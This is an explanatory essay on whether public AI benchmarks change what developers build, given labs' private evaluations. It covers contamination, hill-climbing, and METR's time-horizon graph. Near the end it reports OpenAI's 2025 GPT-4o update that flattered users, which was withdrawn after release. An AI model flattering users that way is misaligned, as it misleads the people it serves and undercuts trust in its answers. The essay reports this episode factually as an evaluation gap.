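# Do public AI benchmarks change what developers pursue, given their private internal evaluations?

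## Public benchmarks, private tests and the worry about targets

An AI benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence systems, made up of a set of tasks, a way of grading each answer, and a rule that turns the grades into a score. Benchmarks let researchers, customers and governments compare models from different companies, and the companies quote the scores when they release a new model. They also run many tests that outsiders never see. Some people who worry about the pace of AI suspect that a new public benchmark speeds up progress on the ability it measures, because it gives developers a clear target. Others think developers already have plenty of targets.

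### One task, from question to score

SWE-bench Verified is a convenient example because its scores were standard in announcements of new models for about a year and a half. It measures whether a model can fix faults in real software. Each task is based on a problem that was reported and later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI worked with 93 programmers to screen 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and kept 500 that had clear descriptions and fair checks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

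One of the tasks concerns SymPy, a library for doing algebra by computer. A user had reported that kernS, a function that reads a formula typed as text, crashed on the input (2\*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable named "kern" before giving it a value. The model receives the text of that report and a copy of SymPy from before the repair, and must edit the code to fix the problem. Grading software then applies the edit and runs two groups of checks. The "fail-to-pass" checks failed on the old code and should now succeed. In this task, they require kernS to accept (2\*x)/(x-1) and return the right formula. The "pass-to-pass" checks succeeded on the old code and must still succeed. The task counts as solved only if every check in both groups succeeds, so a repair that breaks something else gets no credit.

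The score is the percentage of the 500 tasks solved. In August 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2%, or 166 tasks. The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, search them and make edits. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the same GPT-4o scored only 23% with a different scaffold.

Code is easy to grade because it either works or fails, but an essay or a customer-service conversation can't be checked that way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes having another AI model mark such answers against written criteria, or having people mark them.

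### What outsiders can see

The model in the SymPy example does not see the checks while it works, but its developer can, because OpenAI made the whole benchmark downloadable. Other benchmarks are much less open. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, separate a benchmark's content (the questions, the answer key, the scoring rules) from its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). A benchmark's makers can publish either one and withhold the other. In practice, there are four main arrangements.

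| Arrangement | Subject of the test | Questions | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | open | open | open |
| Public with a held-out test set | open | some open, some hidden | open |
| Run by an outside body | open, at least in outline | hidden | open |
| Private to one developer | hidden unless the developer discloses it | hidden | hidden unless the developer discloses them |

SWE-bench Verified is fully public, as is most of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford whose makers publish the questions, the models' answers and the scoring code. This openness lets anyone check a score, but it also lets anyone train a model on the questions.

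The usual remedy is a held-out test set. Benchmark makers release some questions for practice and withhold the rest so that developers can't train on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this split as common. Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, similarly gives entrants feedback while they develop their systems but bases the final ranking on questions they have never seen. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out that if a model does better on the open questions than on equally hard hidden ones, the gap indicates how much exposure to the open questions has inflated its score.

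An outside body can go further and hide everything except the scores and a general description. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on images that it withholds from the vendors, often after the test is over, and publishes detailed results. Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, ranks language models on undisclosed questions in its SEAL leaderboards. *M-GATE* (2026), which covers grammar and translation in several languages, also keeps its real questions private but releases a few examples.

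A private internal evaluation is a test that a developer builds, buys or commissions for its own use and need not disclose, though developers sometimes do talk about these tests. In July 2026, the networking company Cisco said it had built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Baack (2026) describes the results in developers' announcements as a selection made for outside readers, unlikely to reflect the full set of tests that a company runs.

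*Public benchmark* means a test whose existence, subject and scores are open to all, even if some or all of its questions are hidden. This covers every arrangement in the table except the last. The definition is deliberately broad because **a benchmark with hidden questions still gives developers a target**. The College Board, for example, closely guards the live questions for the SAT, a US admissions test, but publishes detailed specifications of what the test covers, so pupils know what to study. Similarly, a face-recognition vendor that never sees NIST's images knows that NIST counts how often the software mistakes one person for another and how often it misses a true match, and can work on both.

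Secrecy can, however, change how developers spread their effort. Truong and colleagues draw on an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in which an employer rewards a worker on several measures but does not say which of two sets of weights will apply. The worker cannot safely focus on one measure and so spreads their effort, but still directs it at the measures on the list.

### How a test can guide development

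Before a developer can improve a model, someone has to find out what it does badly. A low score on a software repair test points to a weakness, and reading the failed attempts often shows where it lies. A test is useful for this only if it is neither far too hard nor too easy. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded discussion at a company that builds tests and training tasks, Ege Erdil gives the example of asking a language model to pick up a microphone. The model would score zero, and nobody would learn anything. A benchmark that has become too easy is saturated, meaning it can no longer tell the best models apart. The language benchmark GLUE reached saturation within a year of its launch.

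Engineers also use tests to rank candidate changes to a model. During development, they constantly alter it, for example by using new data, changing the training method or merging two versions. Erdil estimates that a lab makes hundreds of internal versions for every model it releases, and engineers need to score each one to tell whether a change helped.

Developers need many measurements to tell versions of a model apart. Suppose a model solves about half of 500 tasks, with one attempt at each. If each attempt is like a coin toss, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. With 25 attempts at each task, the error falls below half a point. Developers therefore run the same task dozens of times, and they use the tests they trust very heavily.

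Hill-climbing means changing a model repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise its score on a chosen test. The choice of test matters so much because the score determines which changes are kept, even if the developer never trains on the test's questions. Anthropic's engineers warn that a team that checks only whether a model searches the web when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Hill-climbing can also raise a score without improving the model. According to *LLM Olympiad* (2026), once many people watch a benchmark, developers start to iterate heavily on prompt wording and test settings, and these small choices can change who appears to win.

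Finally, developers can use a benchmark as a pattern for training tasks. Each SWE-bench task starts with a project's code as it was before a bug was fixed, and the project's own tests grade the model's fix. A developer can go beyond the benchmark's 500 tasks by applying the same method to thousands of other projects, then train on the results. Erdil recalls that most early training tasks for software engineering took roughly this form, with code and tests copied from public projects.

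### Training environments and contamination

Those training tasks run in what the industry calls training environments, or "RL environments", after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Like a test, a training environment has a prompt that sets the task, a setting in which the model can act, and a grader. After a test, a researcher reads the score and decides what to try next, whereas in a training environment, software uses the grades to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful kinds of attempt become more likely.

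Benchmarks and training environments have the same parts, so one can easily become the other. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them, and found that customers use the same products for both purposes. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking. The training tasks Barber and Denain describe include software repairs in the style of SWE-bench Verified, and one company has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

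Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers leak into a model's training data, so the score no longer measures what it should. This can happen by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes. A developer's software may copy the benchmark's files while collecting text from the internet. It may also pick up blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Later training sets may include similar questions and answers. Some developers may add the test on purpose.

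OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. One task was to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that allowed usernames to end in a stray line break. Given only the task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the exact fix. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes from the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, partly because of this contamination and partly because many of the remaining checks rejected correct answers.

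Contamination and hill-climbing are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the slang terms "benchleaking" for the first, in which actual test examples enter the training data, and "benchmaxxing" for the second, in which developers target a benchmark without seeing its test questions, for instance by writing similar ones or guessing what the grader rewards. The paper found that one public model from the Chinese company Baidu could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, complete with the reference solutions. Keeping questions secret helps prevent such leaks, but imperfectly, since anyone who tests a model over the internet has to send the questions to the company that runs it. Secrecy does much less against benchmaxxing, because a developer only needs to know what the benchmark measures, which its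 makers have published.

### The worry and the reply

Some people worry that publishing a benchmark speeds up development of the ability it measures. Commenters in a February 2026 forum discussion, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, suggested several ways this could happen: companies compete for the top place on a clear target, they get better tools for measuring their progress, and visible gains attract investment.

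The reply, called the redundancy argument, is that developers already get equivalent guidance from their private internal evaluations and from demand signals (usage, user ratings, customer requests and revenue), so they would pursue the same abilities at much the same pace if the benchmark had never appeared. The dispute is therefore about a benchmark's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the benchmark and what would have happened without it.

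## The argument that developers would pursue the same abilities anyway

People who make the redundancy argument usually do it in a sentence or two, often in a comment under someone else's post. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Developers have private tests for the abilities they want.
2. Demand signals point to the same abilities.
3. A public benchmark tells developers little more than they learn from those two sources.
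4. A public benchmark gives developers little extra motive to improve.

If all four are true, publishing a benchmark changes little.

The first three premises are about guidance, but the last is about motive, and it can be false even if the others are true. A company may know exactly how well its model writes software and still move more engineers onto the problem once a public leaderboard shows a rival ahead. Critics can therefore reject the argument without showing that labs lack good tests.

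The premises can also hold for one developer but not another. A company with many programmers as customers soon learns if its model writes bad code, while a university group with no customers has to find out some other way.

Whether the argument holds also depends on the ability. Few customers will pay for knowledge that is mainly useful for making biological weapons, so demand doesn't lead developers to pursue it, and the second premise fails. A benchmark for that knowledge is still unlikely to make companies pursue it, because a higher score would bring in no revenue and would cause them some embarrassment. Companies already pursue other abilities, such as programming, as hard as they can. The argument is most open to doubt for abilities that a developer would value but has not yet thought to measure.

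### Christiano on who learns from published results

In 2023, Paul Christiano gave one of the fullest early defences of publishing. He had led alignment research at OpenAI (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and was running the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals (later METR), tested whether AI models were capable enough to be dangerous, and Christiano wanted it to share more of what it found.

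He argues that a published result mostly informs people who don't work with language models every day, because those who do already have a good feel for what the models can do. Publication therefore has the least effect on the behaviour of the people doing most to speed AI up. They were also already pushing hard enough to run into limits on computing power, investment and trained scientists, so getting more people excited would add less than it once had.

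Christiano also doubted that new ideas depended much on any one publication. His example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered it independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. He thought recent progress had come mainly from larger models and more efficient training, neither of which required detailed knowledge of the models' weaknesses.

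That last point has weakened the most since 2023. Developers now also train models in environments built like benchmarks, so knowing which tasks a model fails is much more directly useful to them than it was then.

Christiano accepted that better evaluations could help researchers make progress, and that people who had underestimated AI might invest more once they saw the published results. He expected most of the acceleration to come through interest and investment. He therefore defended the third premise, on guidance, but made a partial concession on the fourth.

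Christiano had another reason to worry less about acceleration. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and far less on agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks in many steps. He thought this neglect would leave many easy improvements to agents that developers would make quickly once they spent more on them, so making some early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that if work on agents sped up AI by one day now, it would slow later progress by about half a day, for a net speedup of half a day. He was sympathetic to estimates of the later slowdown from zero to 0.9 days, which put the net speedup between a full day and about two and a half hours.

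Christiano's payback differs from redundancy because it reduces a speed-up that has happened, whereas a redundant benchmark never causes one. He noted that the payback must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings the future a day closer. It is largest in neglected areas, and agents are no longer neglected, so the guess of half a day can't be assumed to hold for an agent benchmark published today.

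One reader of the post worried that labs would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tests to show that they had the most capable model, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task, without naming the model that achieved it. A team member replied that the team had done something similar by reporting only how many of the agents completed each task. METR later took similar precautions with its best-known graph, leaving out a leaderboard and not colouring the models by company. These precautions make sense only if a public ranking might motivate developers.

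Christiano has since become more worried about speed. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) introduces a November interview in which Christiano argues that labs should pause further algorithmic progress until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. In 2023 he was ambivalent about many kinds of pause, partly because he thought a day of preparation would be worth more once AI was powerful. His new position fits that reasoning, but it doesn't show whether he still thinks published test results make little difference to the labs.

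### Cotra's survey

In November 2023, the foundation Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for funding to build benchmarks for AI agents. Ajeya Cotra, who led the project, worried that it might speed up AI. Better measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their designs and training methods more efficiently. Before going ahead, she asked 47 experienced people who worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI whether the funding would do more good than harm. The funding also covered other ways of studying what language models could do in the real world.

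Thirty people replied. Eleven called the plan positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Their first reactions were more mixed, with 16 in favour and 11 torn. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been on the positive side.

Cotra asked about net value, not redundancy, so these answers don't show expert support for the redundancy argument. Her invitation said that she expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She thought that the benefits, such as convincing people that powerful AI might arrive soon, outweighed this harm. A respondent could agree with her, including about the acceleration, and answer "positive".

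Cotra also did not choose the respondents at random. She picked people she expected to have independent views and tried to cover the main schools of thought. Christiano was one of them, and Cotra disclosed that the two were married. The best-known texts of 2023 in favour of publishing are therefore not fully independent of each other.

In a published answer, Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said it depended on what the money paid for. He thought a $5 million project to train leading language models in a wide range of game environments would be bad, but smaller training runs costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance. He was concerned that the programme would pay people to build better agents. Benchmark makers need not do this, so his concern may not apply to benchmarks themselves.

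In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra recalled that very few people were working with agents in late 2023 and that only a couple of benchmarks for them existed. Many academics wanted to enter the field, and the programme funded several new benchmarks, including Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Open Philanthropy reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States used Cybench to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

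These benchmarks clearly gave outsiders tests they had lacked. The labs may already have built their own by then, and the history of the programme doesn't show whether they had. But it does suggest that the redundancy argument may be weaker for a new kind of ability than for an established one, because when hardly anyone is working on agents, there are also fewer people inside companies to write tests for them.

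By early 2026, Cotra worked at METR. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she rated METR's software and machine-learning benchmarks among the hardest and best available. Her rating counts slightly against the third premise, because a better outside test is more likely to reveal something a developer's own tests missed.

### Do developers learn anything new?

On the forum LessWrong, Charlie Steiner asked people who regard capability benchmarks for programming and research as safety work to explain why. He could see why someone building an AI to do machine-learning research would want a benchmark that showed where it could improve, but he found it harder to see who else would use the result. He did see the safety value of testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, because a company that improves its product in response to such a test also makes it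 safer.

One commenter, openly guessing at other people's reasoning, suggested that labs might already have all kinds of internal benchmarks and need no outside help, so a public one would mainly let the rest of society see how fast AI was improving. Another said that a shortage of benchmarks was not holding developers back and that adding more was extremely unlikely to make a significant difference. Neither commenter described any lab's private tests.

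A third commenter recalled an argument that a benchmark might measure an ability well but be of little use for training it, because its tasks covered only a small part of the field. This argument applies to a developer that trains on the benchmark's own questions, but much less to one that copies its format, as developers did with software repairs.

A researcher in a separate LessWrong discussion made a stronger case that public benchmarks matter, citing OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. These results showed the whole field that letting a model reason for longer before it answers was promising, and the researcher suspected that many doubters would change their plans as a result. The researcher added that this argument depends on whether the big labs already had internal benchmarks as good as these.

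Even excellent private tests might not have been enough, though. OpenAI could use its own tests to find out that its method worked, but other companies learned nothing from those tests. A rival could run its private tests on OpenAI's model only after OpenAI made the model available. When a developer announces a score on a well-known benchmark, rivals, investors and university researchers can all learn of its progress that day. The third premise is therefore more plausible for what a developer learns about its own models than for what it learns about other developers' models.

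### Do public scores add to the pressure?

Michael Dickens takes the opposing side in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, the forum thread from February 2026. Replying to Charlie Guthmann's opening list of advantages and drawbacks, Dickens called faster AI development the "biggest con by far". He argued that visible progress attracts investment, which contradicts the premise about motive, and that benchmarks help companies learn to build more powerful systems, which contradicts the premise about guidance.

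Dickens's view mostly rejects the redundancy argument's conclusion without answering the argument, since nobody in the thread discussed what labs can already measure in private. The critics also disagreed about the size of benchmarks' effect. Nick Laing expected them to speed AI up only slightly. Guthmann was unsure whether they raise or lower investment, since scores can build enthusiasm or, if disappointing, reduce it.

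The dispute is more concrete for METR's time-horizon graph. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein said that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months over five or six years.

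*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a June 2026 essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, argues that the graph helps cause the progress it records. It compares the graph to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a chip company founder, said in 2000 that his law had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip companies believed they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they all invested enough to keep up.

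The essay's main evidence about AI is a January 2026 article by two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm. They described agents' performance on long tasks as the one exponential curve to bet on, and cited METR's measurements. If the essay is right, METR's graph can speed up AI development because investors act on it, even if no lab trains on METR's tasks or tries to raise its models' time horizons. A good private test would not have this effect, because investors never see it.

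A reader objected that METR published the graph only in March 2025, too late to have influenced any of the earlier models on it. This is a fair point in favour of the view that developers would pursue the same abilities anyway, since the time horizon had been growing exponentially for years without anyone plotting it. But the trend before publication can't show that the graph had no effect afterwards, and the essay is mostly about what investors did after the graph came out.

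One METR researcher, speaking personally in another discussion, proposed a better test. If the graph's main effect were to draw investment into self-improving AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and companies' plans would include targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. The researcher evidently saw little of this, and added that time horizons are much harder to plan around than the next generation of chips. But this test would mostly detect companies and customers using the graph directly, and would miss an investor who became more optimistic after seeing it. The Sequoia article is some evidence of that kind of influence, though a single article can't show that the firm invested more than it otherwise would have.

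Someone writing as an employee of a large lab added in the same discussion that outsiders exaggerate how much labs care about benchmarks. This person wrote that ordinary users choosing between two companies neither know nor care about the scores, and that the lab had its own reasons to work on long tasks, unrelated to METR. The comment is some evidence for the redundancy argument, but lab employees have an obvious interest in seeming to care about users more than rankings.

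Rein's interview supports the argument less directly. He thinks of the trend as something like an economic one, produced by firms that compete to train better models and devote large resources to it. He also explained that METR focused on software partly because developers were already doing so. Benchmark makers who choose a subject because companies are pursuing it can hardly be the reason the companies began, though they may still add to the pressure.

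### Three effects and two comparisons

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "changes", which can mean at least three things.

A public benchmark can help a developer find weaknesses faster or attract more money, and so reach a given level of skill sooner without falling behind in other abilities.

A benchmark can change which abilities a developer pursues without necessarily advancing AI as a whole. Suppose a developer moves ten engineers from customer-service conversations to mathematics because a new mathematics benchmark is attracting attention. Its models will get better at mathematics sooner, but at customer service later.

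**Scores rise without the ability.** Contamination or tuning to the test lifts the score, and the model is no more useful than before.

If the redundancy argument is right, the first two effects do not occur, but the third still could. A company might ignore a benchmark when deciding what to build and still work to raise its score the week before a launch. Showing that developers chase scores is therefore not enough to establish that the benchmark led them to develop any ability sooner.

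Outsiders can find it hard to tell these effects apart, even when the questions are hidden. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the best models then stood. METR had made the topic of each task public. A lab that trained its model on those topics would raise the model's measured time horizon, perhaps by accident. Training on a narrow set of similar tasks would change little besides the score, but training broadly on the topics might also make the model better at them, in which case the same rise in the score would reflect a shift in the lab's effort.

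People on the two sides also tend to make different comparisons. The redundancy argument is usually about one benchmark. Without that benchmark, developers would still have their private tests and the other public benchmarks, and someone else would probably have published something similar before long. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described a cycle in which developers saturate one generation of benchmarks, people make a harder one, and developers saturate that. Removing one benchmark from the cycle may change very little.

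Dickens and Guthmann were discussing benchmarking in general. If there were no public benchmarks at all, no other public test could replace a missing one, and companies would have no shared way to show that they were ahead. Private tests might also be worse, because developers borrow ideas from public ones. Each benchmark could therefore make almost no difference even if the whole practice has made a large one. Someone deciding whether to publish a particular benchmark needs to know the effect of adding that one, whereas critics of the field are usually discussing the effect of having public benchmarks at all.

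### A worked example

A simple formula shows what the redundancy argument requires for one benchmark and one developer. It covers only the first of the three effects, how much sooner an ability arrives. Let G be the number of months a developer gains by having a good test from the start instead of never having one. Let p be the chance that, without the public benchmark, the developer would get an equivalent test of its own, and let D be the delay in months before it did.

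If the developer would have got its own test, the public benchmark saves it at most D months, because the worst it could do in the meantime is stand still. The saving can't be more than G either, since even a developer that never gets a test loses only G. The formula uses the smaller of the two. If the developer would never have got an equivalent, it saves the full G. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives:

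Expected gain = p × (the smaller of D and G) + (1 − p) × G

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a good test is worth six months to any developer. A leading lab has a 90% chance of getting its own equivalent and would need one month, while a small developer has a 30% chance and would need four months.

| Developer | G | p | D | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
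| Leading lab | 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 | 1.5 months |
| Small developer | 6 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 | 5.4 months |

With these numbers, the same benchmark is worth more than three times as much to the small developer. In these terms, the redundancy argument is that p is close to 1 and D is close to 0, so the gain is close to 0.

Of the leading lab's expected gain of 1.5 months, 0.6 months comes from the 10% chance that the lab would never have made an equivalent test. If p fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the expected gain would rise to two months. Showing that a lab has many private tests, or that most of them are good, is therefore not enough, because the gain also depends heavily on how often the lab overlooks an ability altogether.

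The formula also somewhat overstates the critics' case against benchmarks, because it assumes that developers make no progress while they wait for a test. Suppose that reaching the ability takes 12 months with a test and 18 without. In one month without the test, the leading lab does work that would take two-thirds of a month with it, so it loses only a third of a month. Its expected gain falls from 1.5 months to 0.9, and the small developer's falls from 5.4 to 4.6.

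The formula has other omissions that could raise or lower the answer. A misleading benchmark may lead engineers to work on the wrong things, which would make G negative. The formula also ignores other people's public benchmarks, and the gain is smaller if one of them would soon have done the same job. If Christiano is right about payback, part of any gain in a neglected area disappears later.

The formula's most important omission is competition. It treats each developer as working alone with a fixed budget, so it leaves out the fourth premise. A lab might learn nothing from a benchmark but still double the team working on the ability because a rival has taken first place, and the formula would put that lab's gain at zero.

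Gains by small developers can also affect large ones through competition. Suppose the small developer in the example starts eight months behind the leading lab. If it gains 5.4 months and the lab gains 1.5, the gap shrinks to 4.1 months. The ability still first appears only 1.5 months sooner, but the leading lab now has a closer rival and may spend more to stay ahead.

Finally, labs react to what they expect from one another. A commenter under Christiano's 2023 post warned against every major lab building something risky because it expects the others to do so anyway. A public ranking could have the same effect. Each lab could truthfully say that its rivals would pursue the ability whatever it did, even if they all believed they were in a race only because of the ranking. The commenter was discussing ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone had told to destroy humanity, and thought that such expectations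 mattered little there because somebody would have built it regardless of the labs. They matter more for abilities that only a few companies can afford to develop.

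## What private evaluations developers have and how they use them

The first premise of the redundancy argument is that developers have private tests for the abilities they want. The leading labs certainly have many such tests. They describe some in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany new models. People who train models have also explained what such tests are for. It is harder to tell whether the tests cover everything a lab would want to improve.

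### Tests made from a company's own work

A lab's own code makes good test material because outsiders have never seen it and the staff know what a correct answer looks like. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) includes a test called OpenAI PRs, after "pull requests", which are proposed changes to shared code. The format resembles SWE-bench Verified, but the model has to reproduce changes that employees made to OpenAI's own projects. o3 succeeded on fewer than half the tasks.

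OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) describes a test built from 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, such as a training run that went wrong for no obvious reason. The model gets the code and records from the time and has to find the cause. GPT-5 scored about 2%. This result helped a safety team judge whether the model could do OpenAI's research, but the test was too hard to guide engineers' daily work.

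Some of Anthropic's research tests avoid this problem by measuring speed. In one, from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model, and it is scored on how much faster the program runs. Even a slight improvement raises the score, and the score has no maximum.

OpenAI tested models on its own code well before they could edit it competently. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it measured how well much smaller models predicted the text of its internal code, and used the results to forecast how well the full model would predict it. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, pointed out in Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* that labs often keep such datasets private.

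### Tasks from experts and from past failures

Labs need outside help to test skills that their own staff lack. For GDPval, a test of professional work, OpenAI had experienced professionals write tasks based on their jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks as a public benchmark and kept the rest, which also gives it a large private test.

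In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for his course on training models, Lambert says the experts who wrote GDPval's tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. He describes having experts write tasks as the new main cost of testing. The experts who worked on APEX, a similar benchmark, averaged more than seven years at firms such as Goldman Sachs and McKinsey.

Developers can get tasks more cheaply from their models' failures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant reports results on its Production Benchmarks, a private set of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that earlier models had handled badly, after its older tests became too easy. The benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so this example comes from safety testing rather than programming or mathematics.

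In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's engineers recommend the same method for testing abilities. They suggest that a team start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Once a model passes nearly all of them, the team reruns them after every change as a regression test, to check that nothing has broken. For Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic first wrote tests for narrow matters such as brevity and file editing, then for subtler faults such as overcomplicating a program.

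Regression tests are the private tests least likely to have a public equivalent, because they record the faults of one company's product. They are also the least useful for finding new abilities, because someone has to notice a failure before anyone can write a test for it. Users rarely report that a model is bad at tasks they have never thought to give it.

### DeepMind's index

A lab with dozens of tests may also want one number for overall progress. A plain average works badly, because the easier tests become saturated. Researchers can instead estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, and choose the values that best fit all the known scores. In one common version, a model's expected score on a test is:

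Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose it is 1. A model with an ability of 2 should score 88% on a test of difficulty 0 and 27% on a test of difficulty 3. A model with an ability of 3 should score 95% and 50%. The same one-unit gain in ability raises the first score by 7 points and the second by 23. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this technique "benchmark stitching". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the resulting index remains useful as long as some of its tests are still hard enough.

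In October 2026, Google DeepMind described using an internal capability index to check whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

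The labs have a safety reason to track the pace of AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes an Anthropic threshold that applies if overall progress reaches double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. Google DeepMind has a similar threshold for progress that accelerates substantially beyond its historical rate.

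An index like this makes any single public benchmark less important to a lab that wants to know how fast it is improving. It helps much less in deciding what to improve, since the same rise could come from better programming or better mathematics. How independent the index is of public benchmarks also depends on its inputs, since a developer can build a private index entirely from public benchmark scores.

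### From a score to a decision

In his lecture, Lambert says that engineers use benchmark numbers to make every training decision, including which data and settings to use and which version to release. He knows this first-hand from the Allen Institute, but he is a well-informed outsider to the leading labs.

One early decision is the data mixture, the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material that a model learns from. Engineers can train several small models on different mixtures, test them all and use the best mixture for the large model. Including a programming test will favour mixtures with more or better code. If no test covers plumbing, for example, a mixture that teaches it well gains no advantage from doing so.

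Later, engineers compare training runs that differ in one setting or method, and they need to separate real gains from chance. While working on the Olmo 3 model, Lambert and his colleagues ran a set of benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. Repeated scores for the same model varied with a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

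The gap between two versions' GPQA scores includes the noise from both, so its standard deviation is 1.48 × √2, or about 2.1 points. To cut that to half a point, so that a real gain of one point would stand out, engineers would have to run the test about 18 times on each version. Repeated runs quickly become expensive. Lambert cites an estimate that an in-depth run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000.

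Lambert thinks a good internal test mainly provides statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference between two runs. A private test can be more useful than a public one on the same subject simply because its makers designed it to give consistent results. This supports the third premise, at least for abilities that a lab already measures.

Engineers also have to choose which version to release, and a gap in their tests can let a flawed one reach users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to approve releases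 checked for flattery.

Labs make many development choices before outsiders can test a model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) records that Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. A public leaderboard could not have guided Anthropic's work on the model during those six weeks. But Anthropic could have run a public benchmark itself, so early access to a model doesn't make public tests redundant.

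Finally, tests influence where a lab puts its effort. Lambert says that labs work to raise their scores on about 50 tests that they treat as priorities, and report a public subset when they release a model. A public benchmark is most likely to change what a lab does by influencing which tests go on that list. It may add an ability that nobody at the lab has thought about, whereas if managers already want better spreadsheet work, someone will write a spreadsheet test whether or not a public one exists.

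Lambert's list also weakens the usual contrast between public and private guidance, because some of the 50 tests are public benchmarks.

### Tests that labs buy or commission

A lab that lacks a test can buy one. The market for training environments has become a major source of tests. Barber and Denain found that customers use these environments for testing as well as training. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Most of that would pay for training, but a lab can hold back some of the tasks it buys to use as a test.

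Labs have also collected tests from their customers. *Building on evaluation quicksand* reports that in late 2024 OpenAI offered to run customers' evaluations for free, up to seven a week, if they shared the tests with the company. Lambert thought good tests were worth far more to OpenAI than the cost of running them.

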